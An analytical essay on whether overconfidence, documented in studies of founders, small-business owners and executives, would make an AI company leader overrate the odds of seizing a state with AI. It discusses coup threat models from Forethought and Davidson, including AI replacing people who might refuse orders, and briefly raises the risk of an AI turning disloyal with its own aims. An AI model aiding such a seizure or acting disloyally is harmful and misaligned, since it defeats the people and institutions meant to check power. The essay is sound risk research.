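# Founders' overestimates of their chances, and what they mean for an attempt to seize power with AI

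## The question and the ideas it needs

People who found companies tend to rate their chances of success higher than the record of similar companies supports. Psychologists and economists have studied such errors for decades, loosely calling them overconfidence. In business, the harm is usually a failed venture and lost money. It could be far greater if the founder ran a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and was weighing whether to use it to take over a country.

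A seizure attempt is an illegitimate bid by the head of an AI company, or a small group there, to use AI to take control of a state or more. There is no known case of one, so a leader tempted to try would have to estimate the chance of success without anything similar to go by. The question is how far anyone could trust that leader's estimate.

### Why some researchers take the prospect seriously

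*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for the risk. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group in Oxford that works on AI strategy. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to go along. The three argue that AI systems able to do those jobs would make refusal matter less, and that a few people inside a few companies might control the most capable systems. The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage a coup, and holds that one could happen even in an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, well beyond what existed when the three wrote.

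At least one head of an AI company, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, shares some of this worry. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, lists the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. AI companies come last, below China's ruling party, democracies with strong AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Amodei thinks the main things the companies lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of the groundwork would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious.

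Nobody has a good estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup. In an August interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance that a company or the government's own leaders would carry one out in the United States at about 10%, and called the figure "very made up". His reasoning is more useful than the figure. Somebody would have to decide to do something egregious, and then it would have to work. Davidson suggested two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, which multiply to 16%. Such a product combines the chance that anyone tries with the chance that an attempt succeeds. Overconfidence affects the first, because a leader who overestimates the chance of success is more likely to try.

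According to Forethought's report, leaders "might only contemplate seizing power if they are presented with a clear opportunity", so safeguards that remove the opportunity might keep them from considering it at all. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Davidson argued that someone with no chance of success has good reason not to dwell on the idea, because other people might notice. That restraint weakens once success looks possible. Davidson also doubts that anyone would begin with a master plan. More plausibly, someone who already has a lot of power keeps adding to it for ordinary reasons, and realises only late on that one more step would be enough to seize control.

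On either account, the leader's decision depends on how the opportunity looks to them. A safeguard that cuts the real chance of success to 5% will probably deter a leader who estimates that chance correctly, but it may do little to deter one who puts it at 50%.

### The argument that it would be a bad bet

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put the sceptical case to Davidson. From the outside, the heads of AI companies seem to have "relatively cushy lives". If one of them tried to seize power while 95% sure that the company's AI would stay loyal throughout, there would be a 5% chance of handing power to an AI with its own aims, which is a poor gamble for someone already so well off.

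Davidson was not persuaded, arguing that a company that releases a powerful system has already accepted its risk of disloyalty, whether the company puts that risk at 5% or 0.5%, and that a seizure attempt might not add much to it. Filan answered that an attempt would mean giving the AI more reach than the company had otherwise planned. Davidson thought this was a good point and agreed that leaders who worry about disloyal AI would hesitate.

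80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds two considerations. Most people who are powerful today would lose out if somebody else took control, so they have reason to resist, which lowers the odds that any attempt succeeds. People who do want power may also hold back for fear that the AI will turn on them.

This argument may well describe most people in such a position, but it assumes they judge their odds correctly. Filan's one in twenty is the leader's own estimate. A leader who believes the figure is one in two hundred sees a much better bet, even though the actual odds are the same.

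### Expected value, believed and true

The expected value of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a driver can pay $5 to park or leave the meter unpaid and risk a $40 fine. The driver puts the chance of a fine at 10%, so the expected cost of not paying is 0.10 × $40 = $4, a dollar less than the meter. But a warden who has kept records on that street for years would put the chance at 25%. The expected cost is then $10, so a driver who doesn't pay is making a losing bet while thinking it a good one.

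The driver's 90% chance of getting away with it is the believed probability, the chance of success that the decision-maker assigns to an attempt. The warden's 75% is the true probability, the chance that a well-informed observer with a sound forecasting record would assign to the same attempt. "True" is a convenient label and doesn't imply that the world contains a fixed number. The driver acts on the believed probability, but how such choices turn out on average depends on the true one. The break-even probability, at which paying and not paying cost the same on average, lies between the two at 87.5%.

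A seizure attempt has the same structure, but its stakes are much harder to value. The leader could gain control of a state, or could lose the company, go to prison or suffer something worse. The calculation is the leader's own, so it includes harm to everyone else only if the leader chooses to count it.

### Three ways to be overconfident

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy complained that researchers were using "overconfidence" for several different errors, and they separated three of them. Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success higher than it really is. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, so that the stated range is too narrow.

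One student can show all three kinds of overconfidence. She takes a ten-question quiz and thinks she got seven right when she got four, which is overestimation. She also thinks she beat most of the class when most of the class beat her, which is overplacement. When the teacher asks for a range that she is 90% sure contains her score, she says six to eight. She gives equally narrow ranges for every quiz that year, and fewer than half of them contain her score, which is overprecision. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges also contain the right answer less than half the time.

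These errors often don't occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves a 6% chance, on average, of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, though the average should be near 50% if the students are equally matched.

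Their explanation, which doesn't require people to be vain, is that a person's estimate is a weighted average of what she expected beforehand and what the evidence now suggests. The poorer the evidence, the more her earlier expectation counts. Suppose everyone expects to score six on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two. A student has a fair sense of how she did, so her estimate of her own score might be ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3. She knows less about how her classmates did, so her estimate of their scores might be ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. She has overestimated her own score by a point, yet she wrongly believes she did worse than her classmates.

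Taking over a state is very hard, so given this pattern, we would expect anyone considering it to overestimate their chances. The inference is loose, though, because Moore and Healy model judgements that people make after a task, when they have some sense of how it went, whereas a leader would be judging in advance.

Overestimation is the form that directly raises the expected value a leader calculates. Overplacement can contribute to it, because a leader may underrate the attempt's opponents. Overprecision is hard to distinguish from overestimation when an attempt can only succeed or fail. A leader who says 90% where the facts support 50% both overrates the chance and is too certain. Moore and Healy find the same problem in about three quarters of the studies of overestimation, because those studies ask people how sure they are of single answers.

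Loose use of the word "overconfidence" has also made the evidence on business harder to interpret. The blogger Jason Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that drivers' belief that they are better than average is no evidence that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger. Vörös (2020), in *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation*, attributes conflicting results in research on founders partly to differing definitions and to measures that mix the forms of overconfidence. For example, one study of laboratory market games pointed to overestimation as the reason too many people enter a market, while another pointed to overplacement. Vörös's analysis of a large international survey of entrepreneurs favours overestimation, since new founders' overconfidence centred on themselves and had little to do with comparing themselves with others. It also links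 starting a business to excessive certainty in beliefs that support the decision.

### Calibration, and why one attempt proves so little

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Professional golfers' calibration is easy to check on six-foot putts because they face a great many of them. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins writes that they typically believe they sink about 75% of these putts, while the average is closer to 55%.

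An attempt to seize power would provide only one outcome against which to check the leader's forecast, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose the leader puts the chance of success at 70% and the attempt fails. That doesn't contradict the forecast, because an attempt with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten. Success wouldn't have confirmed the forecast either, since an attempt with a 10% chance can also succeed.

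A failure can still shift opinion somewhat. If the leader had put the chance of success at 70% and an outsider had put it at 10%, failure was three times as likely by the outsider's estimate (90% against 30%). That is a reason to lean towards the outsider's estimate, but it is far from enough to show that the leader's forecast was miscalibrated.

Groups are another matter. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a quiz, when in fact 20 of them scored above it. No single student's forecast is refutable, since each allowed for some chance of being wrong. Taken together the forecasts look bad. If the 90% had been right and the students' errors independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more such misses only about once in 500 classes. (Students who sit the same quiz share some of their errors, so the real odds would be less extreme.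 Founders who live through the same recession present the same difficulty.)

Researchers therefore study founders in groups, and their findings describe the group. Some founders in it may judge their own chances well. Any claim that a particular leader's estimate is inflated has to rest on other people's records or on that leader's forecasts about other things. Waiting for the result and then calling the leader overconfident would not help. Collins observes that people rarely assess overconfidence beforehand and mostly mention it in stories about someone's fall.

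### What would have to hold

Founders' overconfidence matters to an attempt to seize power with AI only if four conditions are met, and any one of them could fail even if the other three hold.

The comparison with founders only works if they really do overestimate their chances. They may quote high odds because they are selling something, or because they were surveyed at a hopeful moment. A high failure rate doesn't by itself show overconfidence, since founders may know the odds are poor and still think the prize is large enough to justify the risk.

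The evidence about founders also has to apply to the heads of the leading AI companies. They are a handful of people who have succeeded where most founders fail, and they can call on expert advice, so what holds for founders on average may not hold for them.

Someone opening a restaurant can find out how many restaurants close within a few years. A forecast based on how similar undertakings turned out is called the outside view, and it can correct the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the plan. A leader considering a seizure of power with AI has no such record, so an inflated estimate might go uncorrected. The lack of precedent might equally make the leader more cautious than someone opening a restaurant, because the step is so strange and dangerous.

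Finally, overestimation makes a bad bet look good only when the believed probability is above break-even and the true probability is below it. The driver who believes the chance of escaping the fine is 90% when it is really 88% loses nothing by the mistake, because both figures are above the break-even point of 87.5%. A leader with so much to lose that even a 95% chance would not be tempting will probably not make the attempt, however inflated the estimate. And if the true probability is already above break-even, the attempt is worthwhile to the leader even without an overestimate, so better calibration would not prevent it.

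## What founders say their chances are, and how their ventures turn out

To find out whether founders overestimate their chances, a researcher could ask them for their odds, wait a few years and count how many succeeded. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reported only the odds founders gave, but writers on founders' optimism were still citing the result decades later.

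### A survey of new owners

In the spring of 1985, three researchers surveyed members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an American small-business association. They selected 2,994 people who had become business owners in 1984 or 1985 and had been in business for a median of 12 months. About 64% had started their firms and 30% had bought them. Nearly half were in retail. They had a good deal at stake, since half had invested $20,000 or more and the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week.

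Cooper and colleagues asked each owner for "the odds of your business succeeding", and then for the odds of "any business like yours". Owners answered both on an 11-point scale, from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

| Odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 or better | 95% of owners | 78% of owners |
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |

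Most owners (68%) gave their own business better odds than they gave similar firms, while 27% gave the same odds and 5% gave worse. About a third of the owners who were certain of their own success gave businesses like theirs an even chance or worse.

Cooper and colleagues also had data on nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as a college education, previous ownership of a business, the number of partners and the amount of starting capital. Owners with more of these advantages were barely more confident than the rest, which suggests that owners weren't judging their odds on the evidence. The nine factors together accounted for 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves, and 2% of the variation in the gap between those odds and the odds they gave similar firms.

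That test has two weaknesses. The nine factors may not predict success very well, since Cooper and colleagues call the earlier research "spotty". And a third of all owners chose the top of the scale, so many of the best prepared could not express more confidence than the rest.

### What the survey leaves open

The question didn't define success. An owner who only wanted to cover the rent for a few years could reasonably give higher odds than one who hoped to get rich. Later accounts tend to leave out this ambiguity. *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* (Kappes and Sharot, 2015), a review for the British innovation charity Nesta, presents the answers as beliefs about survival, though the question didn't use that word.

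The 1988 paper also doesn't report how these owners fared. Cooper and colleagues planned to follow them for two more years, and in the meantime compared their answers with older statistics, in which 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. They reasoned that an objective group of owners would put their chances at 5 in 10 at most. But a business can change hands because it is doing well and somebody wants to buy it. In the survey, 30% of the owners had bought their firms, and each of those sales would count in such statistics as the end of the seller's business.

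The benchmark is also too low for firms that had already lasted a year. In one large government study that Cooper and colleagues cite, 54 of every 100 businesses lasted more than 18 months under the same owner, and 29 lasted more than four and a half years. A business that had passed 18 months therefore had a 29/54, or 54%, chance of passing four and a half years. Another study, which traced firms through the Yellow Pages, found that 66 in 100 lasted two years and 50 lasted five, so a firm that had lasted two years had a 76% chance of lasting five. The owners' average of 8.1 in 10 is above both figures, but only slightly above the second.

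Survival probably wasn't why owners rated their own firm above "any business like yours", since those who had only just started were as confident as those who had been going for 16 months or more. Having lasted a year might also justify some owners in giving the higher rating, though, if they took the phrase to include firms that had yet to open.

Another difficulty is that all these people had already committed themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it, whether it is a job, a political candidate or a bet on a horse. They call this post-decisional bolstering, and Cooper and colleagues think it may account for much of what they found. If an owner arrived at odds of 9 in 10 only after deciding to start, those odds cannot have influenced the decision. The estimate that would matter for a seizure attempt is the one the leader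 makes before deciding.

Kappes and Sharot describe a 2012 study by Dawson and colleagues that separates earlier optimism from bolstering. It used a British survey that follows the same households over time. People who went on to start a business were already more optimistic than people who did not, and they became more optimistic still after starting. So bolstering is real, but it adds to an existing difference. It could also affect a leader earlier than the word "post-decisional" suggests. If Davidson is right that someone would come to seize power through a series of smaller steps, each step is a choice that the leader will want to think well of.

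The 1985 survey is good evidence that new owners are very confident and that most of them expect to do better than firms like their own. It cannot show how large their error was, or even that an owner who answered 7 in 10 was wrong. But nearly a thousand owners answered 10 in 10, and that forecast was too high unless every one of them succeeded by their own standard.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

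Other researchers have asked founders about a definite event and then checked whether it happened. In *Are individuals entering self-employment overly optimistic?* (2010), Cassar studied Americans who were still setting up their businesses. According to Kappes and Sharot, 81% of them expected to end up with an operating business, and 48% did. They made these forecasts before they had a business to defend, and it is much easier to tell whether a business is operating than whether it is succeeding.

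*Why are all new entrepreneurs better than average?* (2005), published by the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy, made a similar comparison using start-ups that were four months old. 87% of the founders expected to last at least three years, while the actual survival rate was around 60%. The researchers tested explanations other than optimism, but the gap was not due to the framing of the question, careless answers from busy people, the founders' attitudes to risk or difficulty with calculating probabilities. When the researchers prompted founders to think again, a third of them changed their estimates.

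A gap between the share of founders who expect an outcome and the share who achieve it suggests overestimation but doesn't prove it. Suppose every founder in a group knows that their venture has a 60% chance of surviving. Asked simply whether they expect it to survive, all of them could truthfully say yes, because survival is the likelier outcome. Then 100% would expect to survive and 60% would do so, even though nobody had misjudged their chances. To show overestimation, researchers need each founder's stated probability.

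*Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) examines forecasts as probabilities, for people starting businesses in the United States and for new firms in Finland. In both countries, founders were too optimistic on average. The article also tests the forecasts' resolution, which earlier work on founders had overlooked. Resolution is how well a set of forecasts distinguishes cases where something will happen from cases where it won't.

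Resolution differs from calibration. If 60 of 100 new firms will survive, a forecaster who gives every firm a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to a bank deciding which firms to lend to. A second forecaster gives 95% to each firm that will survive and 85% to each firm that will fail. Her average forecast of 91% is far too high, but the bank could use her forecasts to pick out every survivor.

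The founders' expectations were too high on average and could "barely distinguish survival from exits". A founder who was unusually sure of surviving was hardly more likely to survive than one who was less sure. According to the article, telling founders how many similar firms survive could bring their forecasts down to a more realistic level, but it would not help anyone predict which firms will survive.

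If the same holds for bolder plans, a leader's strong confidence in a plan is a poor reason for anyone else to believe in it. An adviser who thought the plan had a 20% chance of success would have little reason to change that estimate after hearing the leader say 90%. However, the founders in these studies were predicting whether ordinary businesses would survive, and a forecast about seizing a state would rest on quite different information.

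Kappes and Sharot believe that founders know the odds for businesses like theirs but exempt themselves. Cooper's owners, who gave similar firms a 5.9 in 10 chance, fit that description fairly well. But about a quarter of the founders in the 2014 article gave no estimate for a typical venture, and some of them may never have considered the question. Where founders did give one, the estimates were less overoptimistic.

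Founders also vary widely around these averages. The same three researchers had reported in *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (2012) that some founders were excessively optimistic, while a small subset had unbiased expectations. In both countries, founders with more education and more experience in their industry were less overoptimistic. Cooper and colleagues found that preparation made almost no difference, but they had only the odds that owners stated. The two findings can both hold if well-prepared founders state the same odds as everyone else and then do better, which makes their error smaller.

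### Whether the business happens at all

Tax records cover many more people. In the United States, a business that intends to pay wages must first apply to the Internal Revenue Service for an identification number. Applicants state on the form when they expect to start paying wages and how many people they expect to employ. In *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, Dinlersoz and Ma (2026) compared the answers on 17 million applications with what the applicants went on to do.

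On average, applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in their first year, mainly because some expected to become employers and never did. Those who expected to become employers and did so typically employed more people than they had forecast.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten applicants each expect to open a business with five employees. Six never open, and the other four open and hire six people each. The average forecast was five employees, more than double the average result of 2.4. But all four who opened had forecast too few employees, so a researcher who studied only them would conclude that founders underestimate.

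So the applicants were wrong mostly about whether the business would happen at all, which in an expected-value calculation is the probability rather than the payoff. For a leader weighing an attempt to seize power, this suggests that the estimate to distrust most is the chance of success, even if the leader is realistic about what would follow. A would-be employer who never hires can at least run a smaller business alone, but it is hard to see an equivalent fallback for someone who has tried and failed to take over a state.

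The low share of applications that lead to jobs can make disappointment among founders look more common than it is. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Startups and Job Creation in the COVID 19 Economy* put the share that become businesses with employees at only 9%. But people apply for employer identification numbers for many reasons, including opening a bank account, and a large share of them never planned to hire. Even among applications that the Census Bureau considers relatively likely to produce an employer, about two-thirds may never lead to a hire, according to Brian Headd, a research economist at the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. A fair number of those still become businesses without employees. Dinlersoz and Ma's comparison is useful because, unlike these rates, it accounts for what the applicants expected.

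Much of the excess optimism that Dinlersoz and Ma found may disappear before anyone has spent much money. Filling in a form takes little effort, and someone who then discovers that the rent is too high and gives up has lost almost nothing by being too hopeful. They can account for the pattern with a model in which people start with different beliefs, learn more, and in some cases drop out before they open a business. Some of the optimism remains, since the Finnish founders in the 2014 article had already opened their firms and their forecasts were still too high. A person considering a seizure of power might also learn something discouraging and give up, but only if they could learn it before acting.

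The applicants' forecasts did have some predictive value. People who expected more employees were more likely to become employers, and those who did tended to employ more people. An applicant who expected ten more employees than another would typically end up with a larger workforce, but by fewer than ten. Founders' survival forecasts seem to be less informative, perhaps because headcount is easier to predict. Someone planning a restaurant knows that it will need more staff than a bookkeeper's office, even without knowing whether it will survive.

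### Whether experience corrects it

Kambourova and Stam (2017), in *Entrepreneurs’ Over-optimism During the Early Life Course of the Firm*, examined whether founders of Dutch start-ups learn to forecast better by running their businesses. Of 1,938 firms that joined an annual survey, 612 were still taking part after six years. Kambourova and Stam assessed the founders' optimism at three points. At the first, they classed founders as over-optimistic if their firm was doing worse than its business plan. At the other two, they classed founders as over-optimistic if they had aimed to hire staff but had not done so three years later.

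By these measures, 11% of the 612 founders were over-optimistic at the start. The share fell from 27% at the second point to 20% at the third. The first figure isn't comparable with the other two, because missing a business plan is a different test from failing to hire.

Individual founders did not always improve. Among those who had started out working alone, founders who fell short of their business plan were 14.5 percentage points more likely than the rest to be over-optimistic about hiring at the second point in time. Those who were over-optimistic then were about 23 percentage points more likely to be so again at the third. Kambourova and Stam found no such persistence among founders whose firms had employees from the start.

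Only 99 of the firms were in the employer group, too few to conclude that employers learn from their mistakes. The margin of error on the link between missing the business plan and later over-optimism is about 28 percentage points in either direction, so a link as strong as the one among people working alone could easily have gone undetected. Evidence that employers do learn would be encouraging, since the head of an AI company is an employer on a very large scale.

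Over-optimistic founders were also more likely to drop out of the survey. In the full sample of 1,938, Kambourova and Stam classed 314 founders as over-optimistic in the first year. By the sixth year, 79% of them had left the survey, compared with 66% of the others. Some had only moved or stopped answering, but others must have closed their businesses, and much of the evidence on whether the error persists was lost with them. Kambourova and Stam acknowledge that this probably leads them to understate how persistent the error is. The business-plan measure also cannot distinguish a founder who planned too hopefully from one who planned sensibly and had bad luck.

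The earlier research they review is just as mixed. One study found that founders become less optimistic relative to others as they gain experience. Another found that people reported less over-optimism after their businesses failed, although some who failed repeatedly stayed as hopeful as before. Other authors argue that founders protect their self-esteem after a failure by blaming outside events. If people learn more from failure than from success, those who have mostly succeeded have had less chance to learn.

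### Studies that do not find the bias

Lowe and Ziedonis (2006), however, found no link between efforts to commercialise inventions from American universities and overoptimism among entrepreneurs, according to *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*. The same article mentions Hogarth and Karelaia (2012), who questioned whether overconfidence drives people to enter markets, because a group's errors can be unbiased on average and still lead to too many failures if the people who overestimate their chances are the ones who go ahead.

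A link may exist even though none was found, and Lowe and Ziedonis studied what happened to inventions, whereas the surveys recorded what founders said about their odds. Still, their setting is closer to a technology company than Cooper's shops and service firms are. Cooper and colleagues note that high-technology firms seem to succeed much more often than new businesses in general, and founders with better odds have less room to overestimate them. A founder who says 90% is 40 points too high if the true probability is 50%, but only 10 points too high if it is 80%.

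## How well executives and owners forecast once they are in charge

An owner sees sales figures every quarter and so soon has a chance to notice bad forecasts, whereas a founder learns only once whether a firm survives. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested how well people already running businesses predict their sales, and paid them for accuracy.

### Forecasts made for money

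The three economists worked with a payments company that serves more than a million American businesses. In ten survey waves from 2019 to 2024, they asked owners how much revenue would pass through the company's system over the next three months, and later compared the forecasts with the company's records. The 6,594 participating firms made 18,060 forecasts. The median firm had two employees, and about 94% of the answers came from a founder or current chief executive. A forecast within 10% of the outcome usually earned the owner $25, and in some later waves as much as $400.

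Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual sales. Owners know about pending orders and busy seasons, yet they would have come that close slightly more often by repeating last quarter's sales. In one wave of the survey, owners also estimated their chance of landing within 10%. Their average estimate was 63%, more than three times the actual rate. Few surveys of founders allow such a direct comparison between confidence and accuracy.

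The sales forecasts were 16.3% too high on average. Bloom and colleagues divided each miss by the average of the forecast and actual sales, so a forecast of $120,000 against sales of $100,000 counts as 18% too high. Forecasts were too high on average in all ten waves, by between 4% and 35%.

Individual owners differed far more than that, and the differences persisted, with some owners reliably pessimistic about their own businesses. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, a tenth gave forecasts that were on average at least 37% too low, and another tenth gave forecasts that were on average at least 51% too high. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 30% of the variation in errors.

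Most owners were also too sure of their sales forecasts. Actual sales fell outside the range between their lowest and highest plausible outcomes 39% of the time. Bloom and colleagues found that the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) implied by owners' answers was just under half the actual variance.

Having to predict only part of their revenue doesn't seem to explain the owners' errors. They forecast only the revenue that went through the payments company, about 60% of the average firm's total, and this might be harder to predict than the total. But at firms that took nearly all their revenue through the company, forecasts were still 15.3% too high on average, and sales fell outside the stated range almost as often.

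### Bias and noise

Forecast errors can combine bias, the average miss, with noise, the scatter around that average. Suppose an owner's forecasts for four quarters miss by +$30,000, −$10,000, +$30,000 and −$10,000. The bias is +$10,000, and the noise is $20,000, because each miss lies that far from the average. Statisticians usually square the misses before averaging them, because the result then equals the squared bias plus the squared noise. In thousands of dollars, the mean squared error here is 10² + 20² = 500. If the owner took $10,000 off every forecast, the bias would vanish, but the mean squared error would fall only to 400.

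Noise made up an even larger share of real owners' errors. An earlier draft, *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (2022), attributed 7.3% of the mean squared error in the first three waves to bias and 92.7% to noise. The draft used a different selection of firms and measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so its figures don't match the later ones exactly. In the 2025 version, bias accounts for 3.3% of the mean squared error over all ten waves.

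Owners could have avoided a good deal of the noise in their forecasts. By the draft's figures, using last quarter's sales as the forecast would have cut the mean squared error by about a quarter, and nearly three-quarters of that reduction would have come from less noise. Some noise was unavoidable, because nobody can foresee events such as a large customer going bankrupt.

The "noise" in this calculation can include the consistent biases of individual owners. If one owner always forecasts 40% too high and another always forecasts 40% too low, their errors cancel in the average, and the calculation counts them entirely as noise. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one leader.

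### Four attempts to make owners more accurate

Bloom and colleagues ran four randomised trials from the fifth wave on. They also asked 53 researchers, mostly in economics, to guess the results. The researchers expected 47% of forecasts to be within 10%. They overestimated both this share and how well the remedies would work.

| Trial | Change in share of forecasts within 10% | Change the researchers expected |
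|---|---|---|
| Looking up past sales | +2.0 points | +7.8 points |
| Reward of $400 | +3.5 points | +5.7 points |
| Forecasting practice | No significant change | +10.9 points |
| Thinking through scenarios | No significant change | +9.3 points |

The payments company gives every firm a free online dashboard of its past revenue. In the first trial, randomly chosen owners had to open it and copy out their sales for the last three months before making a forecast. This added about 45 seconds to the survey and cut average optimism by about a third. Bloom and colleagues estimate that time spent looking at the dashboard earned owners perhaps $500 an hour in extra prize money. But owners prompted to use it did no better at forecasting in the next wave. In the 2022 draft, only about a third of owners could say, to within 10%, what they had earned in the previous quarter.

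In the second trial, the reward for an accurate forecast varied at random from nothing to $400. Owners offered $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the question, compared with 50 seconds for those offered nothing. The highest reward cut average optimism by about three quarters but had no measurable effect on the mean squared error, because most of the error was noise. The drop in optimism did not last into later waves either.

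Owners seem able to set aside much of their optimism when it costs them money. Bloom and colleagues suggest that they may otherwise stay optimistic because it helps them motivate themselves, their staff or their investors. Someone considering a seizure of power has far more at stake than the owners' $400 and might also become less optimistic. But an accurate forecast earned owners the reward whether it was high or low. A leader who badly wants a plan to work has less reason to welcome a low estimate, and would suffer from a high one only after going ahead and failing. The reward also did not reduce the scatter in owners' forecasts, so even a leader who had shed all optimism could still be far off.

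In the third trial, owners practised forecasting for up to ten invented firms and saw a suggested forecast after each. Their errors in the exercise roughly halved, but they became no better at predicting their own sales. In the fourth, owners had to list possible outcomes from lowest to highest, with probabilities, before giving their main forecast. This made no difference to their optimism or accuracy. It was a light treatment, though, because the other owners answered the same question after their main forecast and only the order differed. A longer exercise with colleagues might do more.

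In a separate trial with nearly 1,000 firms in Utah, reminding owners of their past forecast errors left them just as overconfident. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, showed one group its errors every month. The typical owner without reminders recalled having made no error at all. The reminders stopped owners from misremembering, but those who overestimated most tended to blame outside events for their misses. A third group had to state and test hypotheses about their business. Owners who took the testing seriously overestimated less, which is some evidence that the error is not a fixed trait.

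### Finance chiefs and the stock market

The businesses in these trials were tiny compared with a leading AI company. Larger firms in the payments sample forecast more accurately, though they were no less optimistic on average. *Do well managed firms make better forecasts?*, a study of more than 20,000 British firms by Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, found that better-managed firms forecast more accurately and were aware of it. Large firms can also employ specialist forecasters, though a leader planning something illegal could hardly ask them to estimate its chances of success. In a 2025 survey by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, 45% of American firms with 500 or more employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten.

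Managers of large companies may not be overoptimistic on average. According to Yang and colleagues, the economist Jose Maria Barrero found this to be true of large American firms in research published in 2022. Owners in Utah, by contrast, overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%.

Overprecision persists among executives. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports on quarterly surveys of senior finance executives from 2001 to 2011. Most were chief financial officers of mid-size and large American companies. Each gave a low and a high estimate of the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year, chosen so that they saw a 1-in-10 chance of the actual return falling below the low estimate and a 1-in-10 chance of it exceeding the high one. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two estimates 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of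 more than 13,300 forecasts.

A single crash can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once, so those 13,300 forecasts are not independent tests. None of the 280 executives who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included what followed. But crashes can't be the whole explanation, because even in the calmest quarters, 59% of outcomes fell inside the ranges, well short of 80%. A follow-up paper, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), found that the figure for surveys since late 2011 was only 24%.

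The follow-up also separates overprecision from optimism unusually well. The executives forecast a return of about 5% on average, and the average outcome was also about 5%. But their ranges averaged 14 percentage points wide, when ranges based on the market's history would have been about 41 points wide. Executives whose range missed the outcome widened the next one by only about two points. They widened it less after each further miss, and by the ninth they didn't widen it at all. Those who started with the narrowest ranges adjusted them least.

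A chief financial officer doesn't control the stock market and may not think hard about a survey that takes a few minutes. Only 5% to 8% of those invited replied. Still, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about the returns on their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, though the researchers could not establish that overprecision caused this.

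Overprecision, or being too sure of a forecast, can distort the estimated chance of success even when the best guess is sound. Suppose a product pays off if it sells at least 100,000 units, and an executive's best guess is 110,000. If possible sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000, the chance of success is 69%. An executive who assumes a standard deviation of only 10,000 will put it at 84%. With a best guess of 90,000, the same mistake lowers the estimate from 31% to 16%. Overprecision therefore makes likely success seem more likely than it is, and unlikely success less likely. A leader whose only error was overprecision, and who expected an attempt to seize power to fail, would be less tempted to try than a well-calibrated leader with the same best guess.

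### What chief executives do with their own shares

Chief executives of large companies seldom answer surveys about their odds of success, so economists have looked for signs of overconfidence in how the executives handle their own money. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) examined the personal holdings of chief executives at 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994.

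Companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If the share price rises well above the fixed price, the holder can use the option and keep the difference, or wait in the hope of a larger gain. Waiting is risky because a chief executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company, and its rules prevent them from selling the options or insuring against a fall. A cautious executive should therefore cash in early. Malmendier and Tate infer that someone who keeps waiting expects the shares to go on rising under their leadership.

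They built three tests of overconfidence on this reasoning. The first classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept options into the fifth year or beyond even though the share price was more than 67% above the fixed price. 58 of 113 (51%) met that test. The second test covered anyone who held an option into its final year, which 85 of 661 (13%) did, and the third covered those who habitually bought more of their company's shares, which 97 of 158 (61%) did. The three samples differ, but the percentages are far enough apart to show how much the result depends on the choice of test.

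Chief executives who were overconfident by these tests invested more when their companies had cash and less when they did not. Malmendier and Tate had predicted this, because a chief executive who overrates the company's prospects will think the market undervalues its shares and will be reluctant to sell new ones to pay for projects.

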